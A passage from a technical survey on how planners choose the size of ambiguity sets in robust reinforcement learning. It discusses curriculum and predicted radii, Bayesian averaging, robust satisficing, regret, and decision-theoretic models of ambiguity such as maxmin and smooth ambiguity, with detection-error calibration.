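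These gains probably come from how the penalty changes the training of an imperfect network, which would also fit the large effect of the auxiliary network's size. The worst case itself cannot easily explain them, even for the random pushes. A total-variation adversary does the most damage by knocking the pole over at once, and it can do this with the same probability after any action. As with the machine, this only multiplies the discount factor by 1 − r. Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, so a policy that never lets it fall is optimal for every discount factor. An exact planner would therefore find the same policies optimal at every radius below 1.

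### How researchers pick the radius

Herremans and colleagues start with r at 0.01 and raise it until nominal performance collapses. They then make the planner end its simulations sooner when its learned models disagree, and repeat the process until robustness stops improving. This gave r = 0.06 for Hopper and 0.3 for Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

The nominal part of this procedure shows how much robustness the planner can add before losing too much nominal return, but not how much the new environment will require. In the running example, the nominal return stays at 6 until the radius reaches 0.3 and then drops to 4.5. A planner who stopped just before the drop would still choose the risky action and earn 4 after the harmful shift, the same as with no robustness. Stopping just before the drop is more useful when several policies have nearly the same nominal return, because the planner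 can then use a positive radius to choose the one with the best worst-case return while losing almost no nominal return.

The cart-pole researchers recommend choosing the radius where the gains level off, but measuring the gains requires a shifted environment, so the choice depends on which shift the experimenter simulates. Under the harmful shift in the running example, the return rises from 4 to 4.5 at a radius of 0.3 and then levels off, so the experimenter would choose a radius just above 0.3. Under a milder shift to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the risky action is worth 5, so the experimenter would choose a radius below 0.3, as they would under the favourable shift.

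In other experiments, the experimenter already knows the true model and uses it to build the set, as Shazman and colleagues did on the frozen lake and Awad and colleagues did with their limits. These tests are a fair check of whether an algorithm works as it should when its assumption holds, but they are circular as evidence about choosing a radius. They rely on knowing the distance to the new environment, and the last section left open how a planner could find it. Making the set large enough to contain the true model isn't always best for the return either. In the multi-agent game, a radius of 0.1 captured most of the benefit against a shift of 0.4.

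Tuning on the test results also makes a method look better than it is. On cart-pole, Ghosh and colleagues tried six radii, including zero, and three values of another setting that controls how strictly the network enforces the worst-case calculation. They say they chose the radius with the best nominal performance, but they report a radius of 0.6 for the random pushes and 0.5 for the other two tests, even though the nominal task is the same in all three. They also chose the other setting separately for each kind of shift. The optimizer's curse applies here too. If all 18 combinations were equally good and their measured returns had independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking one would appear, on average, about 1.8 standard errors better than it was.

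Despite these problems, a planner can learn something useful from a sweep over radii. If the nominal return hardly changes over a wide range, as in the multi-agent game, the planner can add robustness with little loss, and the exact radius matters less. If the same radius works for several unrelated shifts, the planner has some reason to expect it to help with another one. In a limited example of this, Chen and colleagues used the radius of 10 without adjusting it for twelve robot tasks and three tasks in controlling a simulated fusion reactor, and ROMBRL had the best average score in both groups. But every test added the same kind of random noise, so the results provide little evidence about worn joints, heavier loads or broken sensors.

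A stricter test would exclude some kinds of shift from the tuning, for instance by choosing the radius using changes in friction and then measuring the return after changes in mass. The number of different kinds of shift matters more in such a test than the number of runs, much as the number of hospitals mattered more than the number of patients. Running more seeds or episodes would measure the return under each simulated shift more precisely, but it would not show whether the deployed environment will change in one of those ways. Raising the radius gradually during training, as some methods do, would not help either, since someone still has to decide where to stop.

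## Methods that replace the fixed radius with another choice

### Raising the radius during training

An agent that trains against a large ambiguity set from the start may learn very little, because every action looks bad in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) therefore proposes DR-SPCRL, which uses a KL ball and starts with a small radius that it raises during training. In the dual form of the KL problem, the optimal λ is the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. In the running example, λ is about 20 at a radius of 0.025, so raising the radius by 0.001 lowers the value of the risky action by about 0.02.

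During training, a neural network estimates λ for each state and action. After each update of the policy, the algorithm replaces the current radius r with

r − c × [γ/(1 − γ) × (average λ) + 2α(r − R)]

and keeps the result between 0 and R. Here R is the final radius that the user wants, α sets how strongly the rule pulls r towards R, and c is a step size. The λ term pushes the radius down when extra robustness is expensive. The radius can therefore settle below R, at the point where the two terms cancel. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and an average λ of 0.01, it settles about 0.5 below.

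Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with three standard learning algorithms. They trained each policy in the unchanged simulator, then added random actions, sensor noise or random changes to the physical parameters. The table gives average returns over five training runs for one of the algorithms, PPO.

| Test | No robustness | Radius fixed at R | Radius raised steadily to R | DR-SPCRL |
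| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, physics changed by up to 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 894 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, physics changed by up to 50% | 416 | 267 | 413 | 474 |
| HalfCheetah, physics changed by up to 50% | 386 | 478 | 134 | 935 |

Over all the tests, DR-SPCRL scored 24.1% higher than the next-best method, but it was not the best in every test. For example, a Hopper policy trained with the DDPG algorithm on radii drawn at random between 0 and R did better than DR-SPCRL under every size of physical change.

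The user still chooses R, and Satheesh and colleagues set it to 1 in every experiment because a KL ball of that size covers a wide range of changes. This radius is very large and would lower the value of the risky action in the running example from 6 to about 0.3. The main comparison shows that approaching a large radius gradually works better than starting there. It does not test a smaller fixed radius, so it does not show whether the gradual approach beats a well-chosen fixed one.

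It is also unclear how much optimizing for the worst case contributes to these gains. The simulated robots have deterministic dynamics. When the next state is certain, a KL ball contains only the nominal distribution, so an exact calculation would give the nominal value at every radius. Satheesh and colleagues suggest that robust training adds variety and encourages exploration, which seems a more likely explanation than protection against the kernels in the ball.

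### Predicting the radius from current conditions

A radius that suits calm conditions may be too small in turbulent ones. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a neural network to predict a new radius every day for a portfolio of 20 US stocks. The inputs are recent returns, their volatility and other market indicators. One network predicts seven scenarios for the next day's returns and the probability of each, and another predicts the radius of a Wasserstein ball around this forecast. The investor then maximises

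predicted return − radius × ‖w‖ − penalties for risk and trading

where w lists the fraction of the money in each stock and ‖w‖ is its length. The length is 1 if all the money is in one stock and about 0.22 if it is spread equally over 20, so a larger radius leads to a more diversified portfolio.

Guo first fits the radius to the 90th percentile of the forecast error under the day's conditions, then adjusts it in further training that uses the portfolio's results and penalises large radii. The test covered 515 trading days, about two years.

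| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Worst month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | none | 6.9% | −7.3% |
| Forecast, no robustness | none | −25.2% | −17.4% |
| Forecast, fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% | −7.1% |
| Forecast, predicted radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | −7.0% |

Most of the gain came from using a radius, whether predicted or fixed. Predicting the radius gave about the same result as tuning a fixed one on earlier data. The predicted radius was smaller on average, which Guo counts as an advantage, but the return, which is what an investor cares about, was slightly lower.

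Here a chosen percentile replaces the fixed radius, but it controls coverage only loosely. The predicted radius covered the forecast error on about 76% of days instead of 90%, because later training gave up some coverage for better performance. The percentile step was still essential, since without it the radius collapsed to 1 and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year.

An investor's trades are assumed not to affect the next day's prices, so each day is nearly a separate problem. In an MDP, the radius would have to depend on the state and action, and the policy could lead to states with no past forecast errors to learn from. The closest sequential methods enlarge the set where several learned models disagree. In either setting, past errors do not measure kinds of change that are absent from the data.

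### Averaging over plausible models

A planner who can give each plausible model a probability can maximise the average return instead of the worst-case return. Policies that do this for a fixed distribution over the ambiguity set are called soft-robust. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) describes them as between aggressive and robust behaviour. In the running example, a planner who gives the harmful shift a probability of 1% takes the risky action, which is worth 5.98 on average. A worst-case planner whose set includes the shifted kernel takes the safe action however unlikely the shift is.

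Averaging can also make experimenting worthwhile. Suppose an agent has 100 turns and two slot machines. The first pays 1 half the time. The second does not appear in the data, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to pay 1 every time or never pay. A worst-case planner never tries the second machine and earns 50 on average. An agent that tries it once and then keeps the better machine earns about 75 on average, or 49.5 if the second machine never pays.

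Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use a similar example to motivate their method, NEUBAY. It learns from a fixed dataset as follows:

1. Train 100 neural network models of the environment on the data. Together they stand in for a posterior distribution.
2. Simulate many episodes, choosing one model at random for each episode and keeping it throughout.
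3. End a simulated episode early if the models disagree about the next step more than they do anywhere in the data.
4. Train a policy with memory on the simulated and real episodes, so that it can learn to recognise which model it is facing and adapt.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 standard robot datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. On nine other datasets, it averaged 64.7, compared with 73.3. Its results varied widely with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 that covered a moderate range of behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 that covered a narrow range. It did especially badly in mazes, scoring 28.8 against 64.9.

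NEUBAY has no radius, but its results depend heavily on the choices that replace it. With 5 models instead of 100, the score on the first 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 65.9. Ending simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement, instead of the maximum, reduced the score to 22.5. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. The data came from that same environment, so the results show how well NEUBAY handles limited data but don't test it under deployment shift.

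Some methods use a distribution over models but do not weight all of them equally. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the percentile criterion to the probability of completing a task. If ten models were equally likely and the accepted risk were 0.1, the planner could ignore the worst one. With a pessimism-modulated belief, the planner instead draws several models at each step and continues with one that gives a low value. Both methods require the user to supply a prior and a degree of caution.

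DQN-URBE, by Derman and colleagues, uses worst-case values, although it is often grouped with Bayesian averaging. It computes these values over a fixed list of models, then adds a random bonus to the value of each action. The bonus varies more for actions whose worst-case value is more uncertain, which encourages the agent to try them.

Derman and colleagues tested DQN-URBE on a simulated rover that crosses a grid. Each step towards the goal has a 0.005 probability of failure in the nominal model, and the list of possible failure probabilities contained 15 values drawn at random between 0 and 1. The ordinary robust agent never reached the goal, even under the nominal model. This is not surprising, since it planned for near-certain failure. The highest of 15 such draws is about 0.94 on average. A list drawn from a more realistic range might have fixed this without DQN-URBE's bonus. DQN-URBE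 did reach the goal, and its return was less sensitive to higher failure rates than the non-robust agents' returns. In a cart-pole test, it also recovered after the pole's length changed during training, while the robust agent did not. Such recovery requires an agent that can keep learning after deployment.

### Setting a target return

In robust satisficing, the planner sets a target return instead of a radius. In the method's simplest form, the planner chooses the policy that tolerates the largest shift while still reaching the target. In the running example, the worst-case value of the risky action is 6 − 5r, so with a target of 5 it tolerates an L1 shift of 0.2. The safe action is worth 4.5 and misses that target even with no shift. With a target of 4.5, the risky action tolerates a shift of 0.3, but the safe action meets the target however large the shift in the risky action.

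This target-based version gives the same policies as an ordinary robust MDP, and every target corresponds to some radius. For example, a target of 5 corresponds to a radius of 0.2, because the best guaranteed value falls to 5 at that radius. A planner may still find the target easier to explain to others.

Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a different version, which considers every possible distribution and limits how quickly the result can fall short as the distance grows. Applied to the running example with a target of 5, it looks for the policy with the smallest k such that

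value ≥ 5 − k × (L1 distance from the nominal model)

for every distribution. For the risky action, the smallest k is 4, because a shift of 1 can lower its value to 1. But a lottery that picks the risky action one third of the time and the safe action otherwise has a nominal value of exactly 5 and a k of about 1.7, the lowest possible.

| L1 shift | Worst value, risky action | Worst value, lottery | Value, safe action |
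| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.5 |

The two versions therefore lead to different choices when the target is 5. The risky action still reaches the target after a shift of 0.2. The lottery falls below it after any harmful shift, but loses less than the risky action after a large one. A planner whose contract ends if the value drops below 5 should prefer the risky action, while one who pays a penalty proportional to the shortfall may prefer the lottery.

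*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the second version to sequential problems. The method works with the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Under the nominal kernel, the planned visits must be consistent with the transition probabilities and earn at least the target. Under any other kernel, the planned visits to a state s may exceed the number that kernel would produce by at most kₛ times its distance from the nominal kernel. The planner minimises the sum of the kₛ. This is a convex problem if the distance is a norm or the KL divergence, and the paper gives a faster algorithm for large problems.

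If rewards are nonnegative, the target can be anywhere from zero to the best nominal return. Setting it to the best nominal return gives the ordinary optimal policy, and lower targets give more robustness. Ruan and colleagues argue that a target is more tangible than a radius. They also argue that their method, unlike a robust MDP, still limits the damage when the true kernel is far from the nominal one. However, kₛ limits errors in the planned visits, not the loss of return.

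Ruan and colleagues report that in experiments their policies achieved targets much higher than the best worst-case returns of robust MDPs, with average and low-percentile returns competitive with those of other methods. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because their formulation requires a policy to meet the target only under the nominal kernel, while a robust value has to hold for every kernel in the set.

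Other evidence comes from outside MDPs. Long and colleagues found that satisficing improved results on new data in a portfolio problem and a lot-sizing problem (deciding how much stock to order and where to hold it). Li, Xu and Zhan argue in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) that statistical guarantees are easier to derive for satisficing than for worst-case optimisation over a set. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin use satisficing in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) to search for a good design when the conditions of use may shift by an unspecified amount.

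A planner that uses a target still depends on the nominal model. In the earlier example, with the same target of 5, the unlucky eleventh trial would reduce the shift that the risky action tolerates from 0.2 to 0.09. The planner also can't tell from the target whether the tolerance is large enough. Even without that trial, the risky action tolerates only half of the earlier deployment shift of 0.4.

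### Penalties and limits on the loss

Another way to drop the radius is to allow every kernel but add a price λ per unit of divergence from the nominal one, so that the adversary departs from it only where this does enough damage. With the KL divergence, the penalised value of an action is

−λ log E[exp(−v/λ)]

which is the earlier dual form without the radius term and with λ fixed in advance. At λ = 20, the risky action is worth about 5.5, and the adversary picks the same distribution as in a KL ball of radius 0.025. But the price is measured in units of return. If all the outcomes were worth ten times as much, the same price would let the adversary move to a divergence of 0.96. A planner would therefore have to reconsider λ whenever the scale of the rewards changed, although the uncertainty about the probabilities was the same.

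Many methods that learn from fixed datasets use a related penalty, which lowers the reward wherever several learned models disagree. Ni and colleagues added one to NEUBAY with different weights. On the 12 robot datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. No single weight suited every dataset. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, while heavy penalties did considerable harm on six of eight low-quality datasets.

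A planner can limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return and let the algorithm find the weight, instead of choosing the weight directly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do this for perturbed observations in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their adversary changes each of the agent's sensor readings by a small amount but does not change the transition kernel. The results are therefore evidence about sensor noise and deliberate attacks on sensors, not about changed dynamics.

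The user sets the largest acceptable loss as a fraction η of the current nominal return. After each batch of training episodes, the algorithm raises the penalty weight if its estimate of the loss is above this limit and lowers it otherwise. Finding the exact loss would take too much computation, so the algorithm uses an upper bound, which depends on how much the policy's action probabilities can change when its observations change.

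Andam and colleagues tested each method on three simulated robots against 2,328 learned attackers per robot. Under the most damaging type of attack, one version of their method scored 4,802 on HalfCheetah and 3,866 on Walker2d, while the same penalty with a fixed weight scored 3,796 and 401. On Hopper, their method scored slightly lower, at 1,074 compared with 1,129. A tolerance of 20% gave more consistent results than 10% or 50%.

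The Walker2d policy had a tolerance of 10%, but its return fell by 33% under the worst type of attack, from 5,763 without an attack to 3,866. The algorithm omits part of the theoretical bound and estimates some of the bound's constants from data, and Andam and colleagues acknowledge that it can violate the limit.

A tolerance such as "lose at most 20%" is easy to state, but it has no meaning without a limit on the size of the perturbations. Andam and colleagues took these sizes from earlier work. A tolerance for changes in the transitions would also need such a limit. In the running example, the risky action loses 17% of its value in the worst case at an L1 radius of 0.2 and 33% at 0.4, so a 20% tolerance allows it only at the smaller radius. A relative tolerance can also exclude the better option. An action worth 10 nominally and 7 at worst would exceed the 20% tolerance, although its worst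 case is much better than the safe action's 4.5.

### Minimising regret

A planner can minimise the largest regret over the ambiguity set instead of maximising the lowest return. Regret under a transition kernel is the best return achievable under that kernel minus the return of the chosen policy. Unlike the worst-case return, regret accounts for how well a different policy could have done.

At an L1 radius of 0.4, the value of the risky action in the running example lies between 4 and 8. A planner who takes the risk has a regret of at most 0.5, when the risky action is worth 4 and the safe action earns 4.5. A planner who plays safe has a regret of up to 3.5, when the risky action is worth 8. Minimising the largest regret therefore leads to the risky action, whereas the max-min rule leads to the safe one. Taking the risk 87.5% of the time reduces the largest regret slightly, to about 0.44.

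Planners who already have a policy in use and want to avoid doing worse can maximise the smallest improvement over it, evaluating both policies under the same kernel. At a radius of 0.4, a planner who currently plays safe should continue to do so, because switching could lose 0.5. A planner who currently takes the risky action should also continue, because switching could lose 3.5. At a radius of 0.2, the risky action is worth at least 5, so both planners should use it. The method suits a hospital that needs a strong reason to change its treatment policy, but it favours the existing policy, and the hospital has to be willing to defend that.

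Comparing policies under the same kernel can reduce conservatism. For example, a fall in demand that would hurt two ordering policies equally does not affect the difference between them. But planning is harder because the adversary has to choose one kernel for both policies, whereas the ordinary robust Bellman equation follows a single policy. Using regret also does not determine the size of the set, since the largest regret usually grows with the radius.

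### Is a target, tolerance or prior easier to justify?

A target is easiest to justify when it comes from outside the model. A hospital may require a new treatment policy to do at least as well as the current one, and a warehouse may have a contract that specifies a service level. People can discuss such targets without understanding KL divergence. Without an outside requirement, the planner is likely to pick some fraction of the best nominal return, which is no less arbitrary than a radius and inherits any error in the nominal model.

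A tolerance for losses is also easy to discuss, but it has to accompany a radius or a perturbation size and cannot replace it.

A prior over environments requires probabilities as well as a list of possible environments, so it needs more information than a radius does. But it can be easier to support with data, because an average is easier to estimate than an extreme. Suppose the risky action's value at nine earlier hospitals averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the average would be 0.3, so if the next hospital resembles the others, there is fairly good evidence that the action beats the safe one's 4.5 on average. The same nine hospitals would support a radius with a risk limit no lower than 10%. However, the average gives little information about a rare hospital where the action would be disastrous, and a planner who cannot accept that outcome still has to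 decide how bad a case to prepare for.

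## Whether the set states beliefs or attitudes to ambiguity

Two planners could use the same radius for different reasons. In the running example, one uses an L1 radius of 0.4 because she thinks a shift of that size could well happen. The other thinks such a shift very unlikely, but uses 0.4 because he dislikes relying on probabilities he cannot check. After seeing records from more environments, the first planner might reduce her radius to 0.2, but the second might keep his because it partly expresses a preference, much like a dislike of financial risk.

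People who disagree about how to choose the radius are therefore partly disagreeing about what the ambiguity set represents. The first planner needs a rule for deciding which environments could occur, and the second needs a rule for deciding how cautious to be. Economists have studied this distinction since the 1960s.

### Maxmin expected utility

The usual starting point is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A to urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this. If that probability were one half, the urns would be equally good. If it were anything else, one colour in urn B would be a better bet than either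 colour in urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the probability of black lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either colour in urn B is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn A. (These figures treat utility as proportional to money.)

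Their paper, which became a journal article in 1989, derives this rule from six axioms about preferences between "acts". An act specifies a lottery over outcomes for each state of the world.

- **Weak order:** the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
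- **Monotonicity:** an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the person strictly prefers some act to another.
- **Certainty independence:** mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

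The last two axioms replace the stronger independence axiom of ordinary expected utility, which allows mixing with any act. A person can hedge by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B. This wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the toss is worth $50. Under the stronger axiom, the toss could be worth no more than the two bets it mixes.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the worst-case rule represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique if the preferences are non-degenerate. The theorem derives the set from a person's preferences, but a robust planner has to choose a set before computing a policy. The axioms don't determine how large that set should be, because worst-case preferences satisfy them whether the set contains a single prior or all priors.

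The set in the theorem also need not match what the person thinks possible. Someone may think that urn B could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 100 and still value each bet at $40. The set that represents these preferences contains probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the person thinks 0.1 is possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of the set. It can contain the priors of a Bayesian who has more than one, or the possible distributions in a statistical problem, as in Abraham Wald's earlier minimax theory. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the set's members as the distributions that the decision-maker finds plausible.

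A planner may also enlarge the set to keep its choices consistent over time. In the earlier example of two rooms, the same unknown wind helps the robot in one room and hinders it in the other, so trying for the reward of 10 is worth 5 on average whatever the wind. Suppose the robot can instead take a sure 4 once it sees which room it is in. Beforehand, the planner wants it to try for the 10 in both rooms. After the robot sees the room, the worst case of trying is 0, so the planner switches to the sure 4.

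Epstein and Schneider (2003) prevent such reversals by enlarging the set until it is rectangular. The planner then allows for a different wind in each room and plans to take the 4 from the start. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, stress that Epstein and Schneider distinguish the enlarged set, which represents preferences, from the set of laws the decision-maker considers possible. The worst case in the enlarged set has the wind against the robot in both rooms, which the planner knows cannot happen.

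### Models with a separate place for attitude

The α-maxmin model, which Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed in 2004, values an action at

α × (lowest value in the set) + (1 − α) × (highest value in the set)

The set is meant to describe the ambiguity, and α the attitude to it. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary worst-case rule. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts this model because it takes the ambiguity set directly as an input and needs neither a prior over the set nor a penalty function.

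At an L1 radius of 0.4, the risky action in the running example is worth between 4 and 8. A planner with α = 0.8 values it at 4.8 and takes the risk. A fully pessimistic planner with a radius of 0.24 also values it at 4.8, so taking the risk does not show whether a planner has a large set and a mild attitude or a small set and a severe one. For urn B, a person with α = 0.6 who thinks any mix of balls possible gives every bet the same value as a fully pessimistic person whose set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that choices in its own experiment also cannot identify α and the set separately.

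Variational preferences replace the set with a penalty. The planner evaluates a policy by taking the minimum, over models P, of expected utility plus a penalty c(P), so a model with a high penalty is less likely to be the worst case. The fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence in the last section is one example. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, explain that the max-min rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

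The variational model weakens certainty independence, which lets the size of the stakes matter, as it did for that fixed price. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the model's penalty as a measure of the decision-maker's reluctance to entertain a prior. The decision-maker may be reluctant because they find the prior implausible or because they don't worry much about ambiguity, so the penalty also combines belief with attitude.

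Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two more explicitly. Their decision-maker has a probability distribution μ over the possible models and ranks actions by

E_μ[φ(expected utility under the model)]

where φ is an increasing function. The distribution μ expresses belief, and the curvature of φ expresses attitude. A straight-line φ gives ordinary Bayesian averaging, and a more concave one gives more weight to models in which the action does badly.

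In the running example, suppose the only possible models are the nominal one, where the risky action is worth 6, and the harmful shift, where it is worth 4. The table gives the sure value that the planner considers as good as the risky action. It uses φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ), where a smaller ξ means more aversion to ambiguity.

| Believed chance of the shift | Neutral | ξ = 1 | ξ = 0.1 | Limit as ξ goes to 0 |
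| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5.98 | 5.94 | 4.46 | 4 |
| 25% | 5.50 | 5.05 | 4.14 | 4 |

The safe action is worth 4.5, so the planner chooses it in the last two columns. In the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion, the believed chance of the shift no longer matters as long as it is positive. Klibanoff and colleagues accordingly describe the max-min rule as this limiting case of their model.

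Under the max-min rule, greater ambiguity aversion means a larger set. *Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that a more averse decision-maker may therefore choose the less safe action, because the larger set can include models in which the safe action does especially badly. For example, the planner with a radius of 0.4 might add a model in which the safe action is worth only 1 and the risky one is still worth 4 or more, and she would then choose the risky one. By contrast, making φ more concave changes the planner's caution without adding any models.

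Researchers dispute whether the smooth model achieves this separation. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's to argue that the model's foundations do not support the separation. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that their model handles these cases naturally. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave axioms under which preferences uniquely determine the utility function, φ and μ. They study a decision-maker who believes that data could reveal the true law, but a planner who has data only from the old environment cannot expect it to reveal the law of the new one.

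### Does a planner with a prior need a set?

A Bayesian can object that the set is unnecessary, because a planner with a prior over the kernels can maximise the average return, as soft-robust methods do. The average weights unlikely disasters by their probability, whereas the worst-case rule does not.

The worst-case planner may also be using a prior implicitly. Hansen and Sargent explain that when the order of maximising and minimising does not matter, a max-min plan is also the best plan for a Bayesian with the worst-case prior. They recommend a test by the statistician Irving Good, who wrote in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if this prior is reasonable according to one's beliefs. In the running example, playing safe passes this test only if the planner finds it reasonable to give the harmful shift a probability of at least 75%, the threshold calculated earlier. A planner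 who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the policy, even if she agrees that the shift is possible.

The usual reply is that a precise prior may have no justification. Nothing in the description of urn B supports a probability of 0.5 over 0.45, and a planner who knows nothing about a new hospital has no more reason to give a shift a probability of 1% than 10%. A uniform prior does not solve this because it depends on which outcomes the planner lists, as the disaster example showed.

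Hansen and Sargent distinguish not knowing the prior from not knowing the likelihood. A planner who lists three types of hospital does not know the prior if she cannot say how common each type is, and does not know the likelihood if she suspects that all three descriptions are slightly wrong in ways she cannot specify. They argue that not knowing the likelihood is harder for a Bayesian to handle, because there are too many models close to each description to put a proper prior over them. Even flexible nonparametric priors assign zero probability to a large part of the space of possible distributions.

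This is a good argument against relying on a single prior, but a set also requires precision. A ball of radius 0.4 includes a shift of 0.399 and excludes one of 0.401, and a planner who cannot justify a probability of 1% may find that boundary equally hard to justify. Specifying a set takes less information, since the planner does not have to weight its members, but the worst-case rule makes the boundary very important.

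*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses one set of priors to define two kinds of rational choice. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. At an L1 radius of 0.2, the risky action is worth between 5 and 7, so it beats the safe one under every model and the choice does not depend on pessimism. At 0.4, the risky action is better under some models and worse under others, so the planner needs the worst-case rule to decide. A planner who reports both results shows the user whether the decision follows from the set alone or also from an attitude to ambiguity.

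### Models that are hard to detect

Hansen, Sargent and several co-authors developed a way to choose the amount of robustness from data. The idea is to guard against models that a statistician would find hard to tell apart from the nominal one with the data available. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a degree of robustness and compute the corresponding worst-case model.
2. Imagine a sample of T observations from the nominal model. A likelihood-ratio test picks whichever model makes the sample more probable. Find the probability that it picks the wrong one.
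3. Do the same for a sample from the worst-case model, and average the two probabilities. This average is the detection error.
4. Adjust the degree of robustness until the detection error reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

A detection error of 50% means that the test does no better than a coin toss, while a low one means that the difference would probably have shown up in the data already.

The calculation is simple for a normal distribution. Let the observations have variance 1 and a mean of 0 under the nominal model and w under the alternative. The test picks whichever mean is closer to the sample average. The sample average has a standard error of 1/√T, so the test makes a mistake when chance moves the average by more than |w|/2 towards the wrong mean. The probability of this is

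detection error = Φ(−|w|√T/2)

where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting the error to 10% gives |w| = 2.563/√T. The KL divergence per observation is w²/2.

| Observations | Largest mean shift in the set | KL divergence per observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.0033 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.00033 |

If the nominal mean is the sample average, this set is almost the same as a 99% confidence interval, which extends 2.576/√T on each side. The rule is then close to the rules for sampling error, although its motivation is different.

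Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) used detection errors to reinterpret a puzzle about stock returns. An earlier model by Thomas Tallarini could explain the returns only if people were extremely averse to risk, with a coefficient of about 50 when consumption follows a random walk. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such values in people's other decisions. Barillas and colleagues showed that the same coefficient could instead reflect moderate doubts about the model of consumption growth. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, calculates that with their 235 quarters of US data, a coefficient of 50 corresponds to a detection error of 3.0%, which means a test picks the right model 97% of the time. It is therefore debatable whether the feared model is hard to detect.

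The detection error gives different models a common scale. In QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on this research, a detection error of 10% corresponds to a coefficient of about 34 if consumption follows a random walk and about 168 if it tends to return to a trend.

The lecture also shows that behaviour can reveal little about why an agent is cautious. An agent who is very averse to risk has the same preferences over the lecture's consumption plans as one who doubts the model but faces a penalty for departing from it. Similarly, for a given stream of consumption, an agent who considers every model within a fixed entropy limit would lead to the same asset prices as one who believes the pessimistic model.

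It is unclear whether the detection error measures belief or attitude. Hansen, Sargent and Wang use it in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* to constrain a parameter that governs "the taste for robustness". But a pure taste need not change when a statistician collects more data, and under this rule a hundred times as much data reduces the permitted mean shift to a tenth of its size. The rule makes more sense as a limit on which doubts remain reasonable given the data.

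For the same reason, the rule does not cover a change that has not yet happened. In the running example, the test between (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) checks whether the good or the bad state has occurred more often. With ten observations from the old environment, the detection error is about 23%, so a 10% threshold keeps the shifted model in the set. After a little over 30 observations, the threshold excludes it. By then, the planner has good evidence that customers have not yet changed their habits, but no evidence about whether they will.

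A planner could instead base the set on a hypothetical test of data collected after deployment. If she plans to review the policy after 30 observations, she could guard against every change that a test on those observations would probably miss. This links the set to a monitoring schedule, and the set no longer shrinks as old data accumulate. But the set then reflects how long a change could go unnoticed rather than how likely it is, and a larger change could still do serious harm before the review.

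### Demands that conflict

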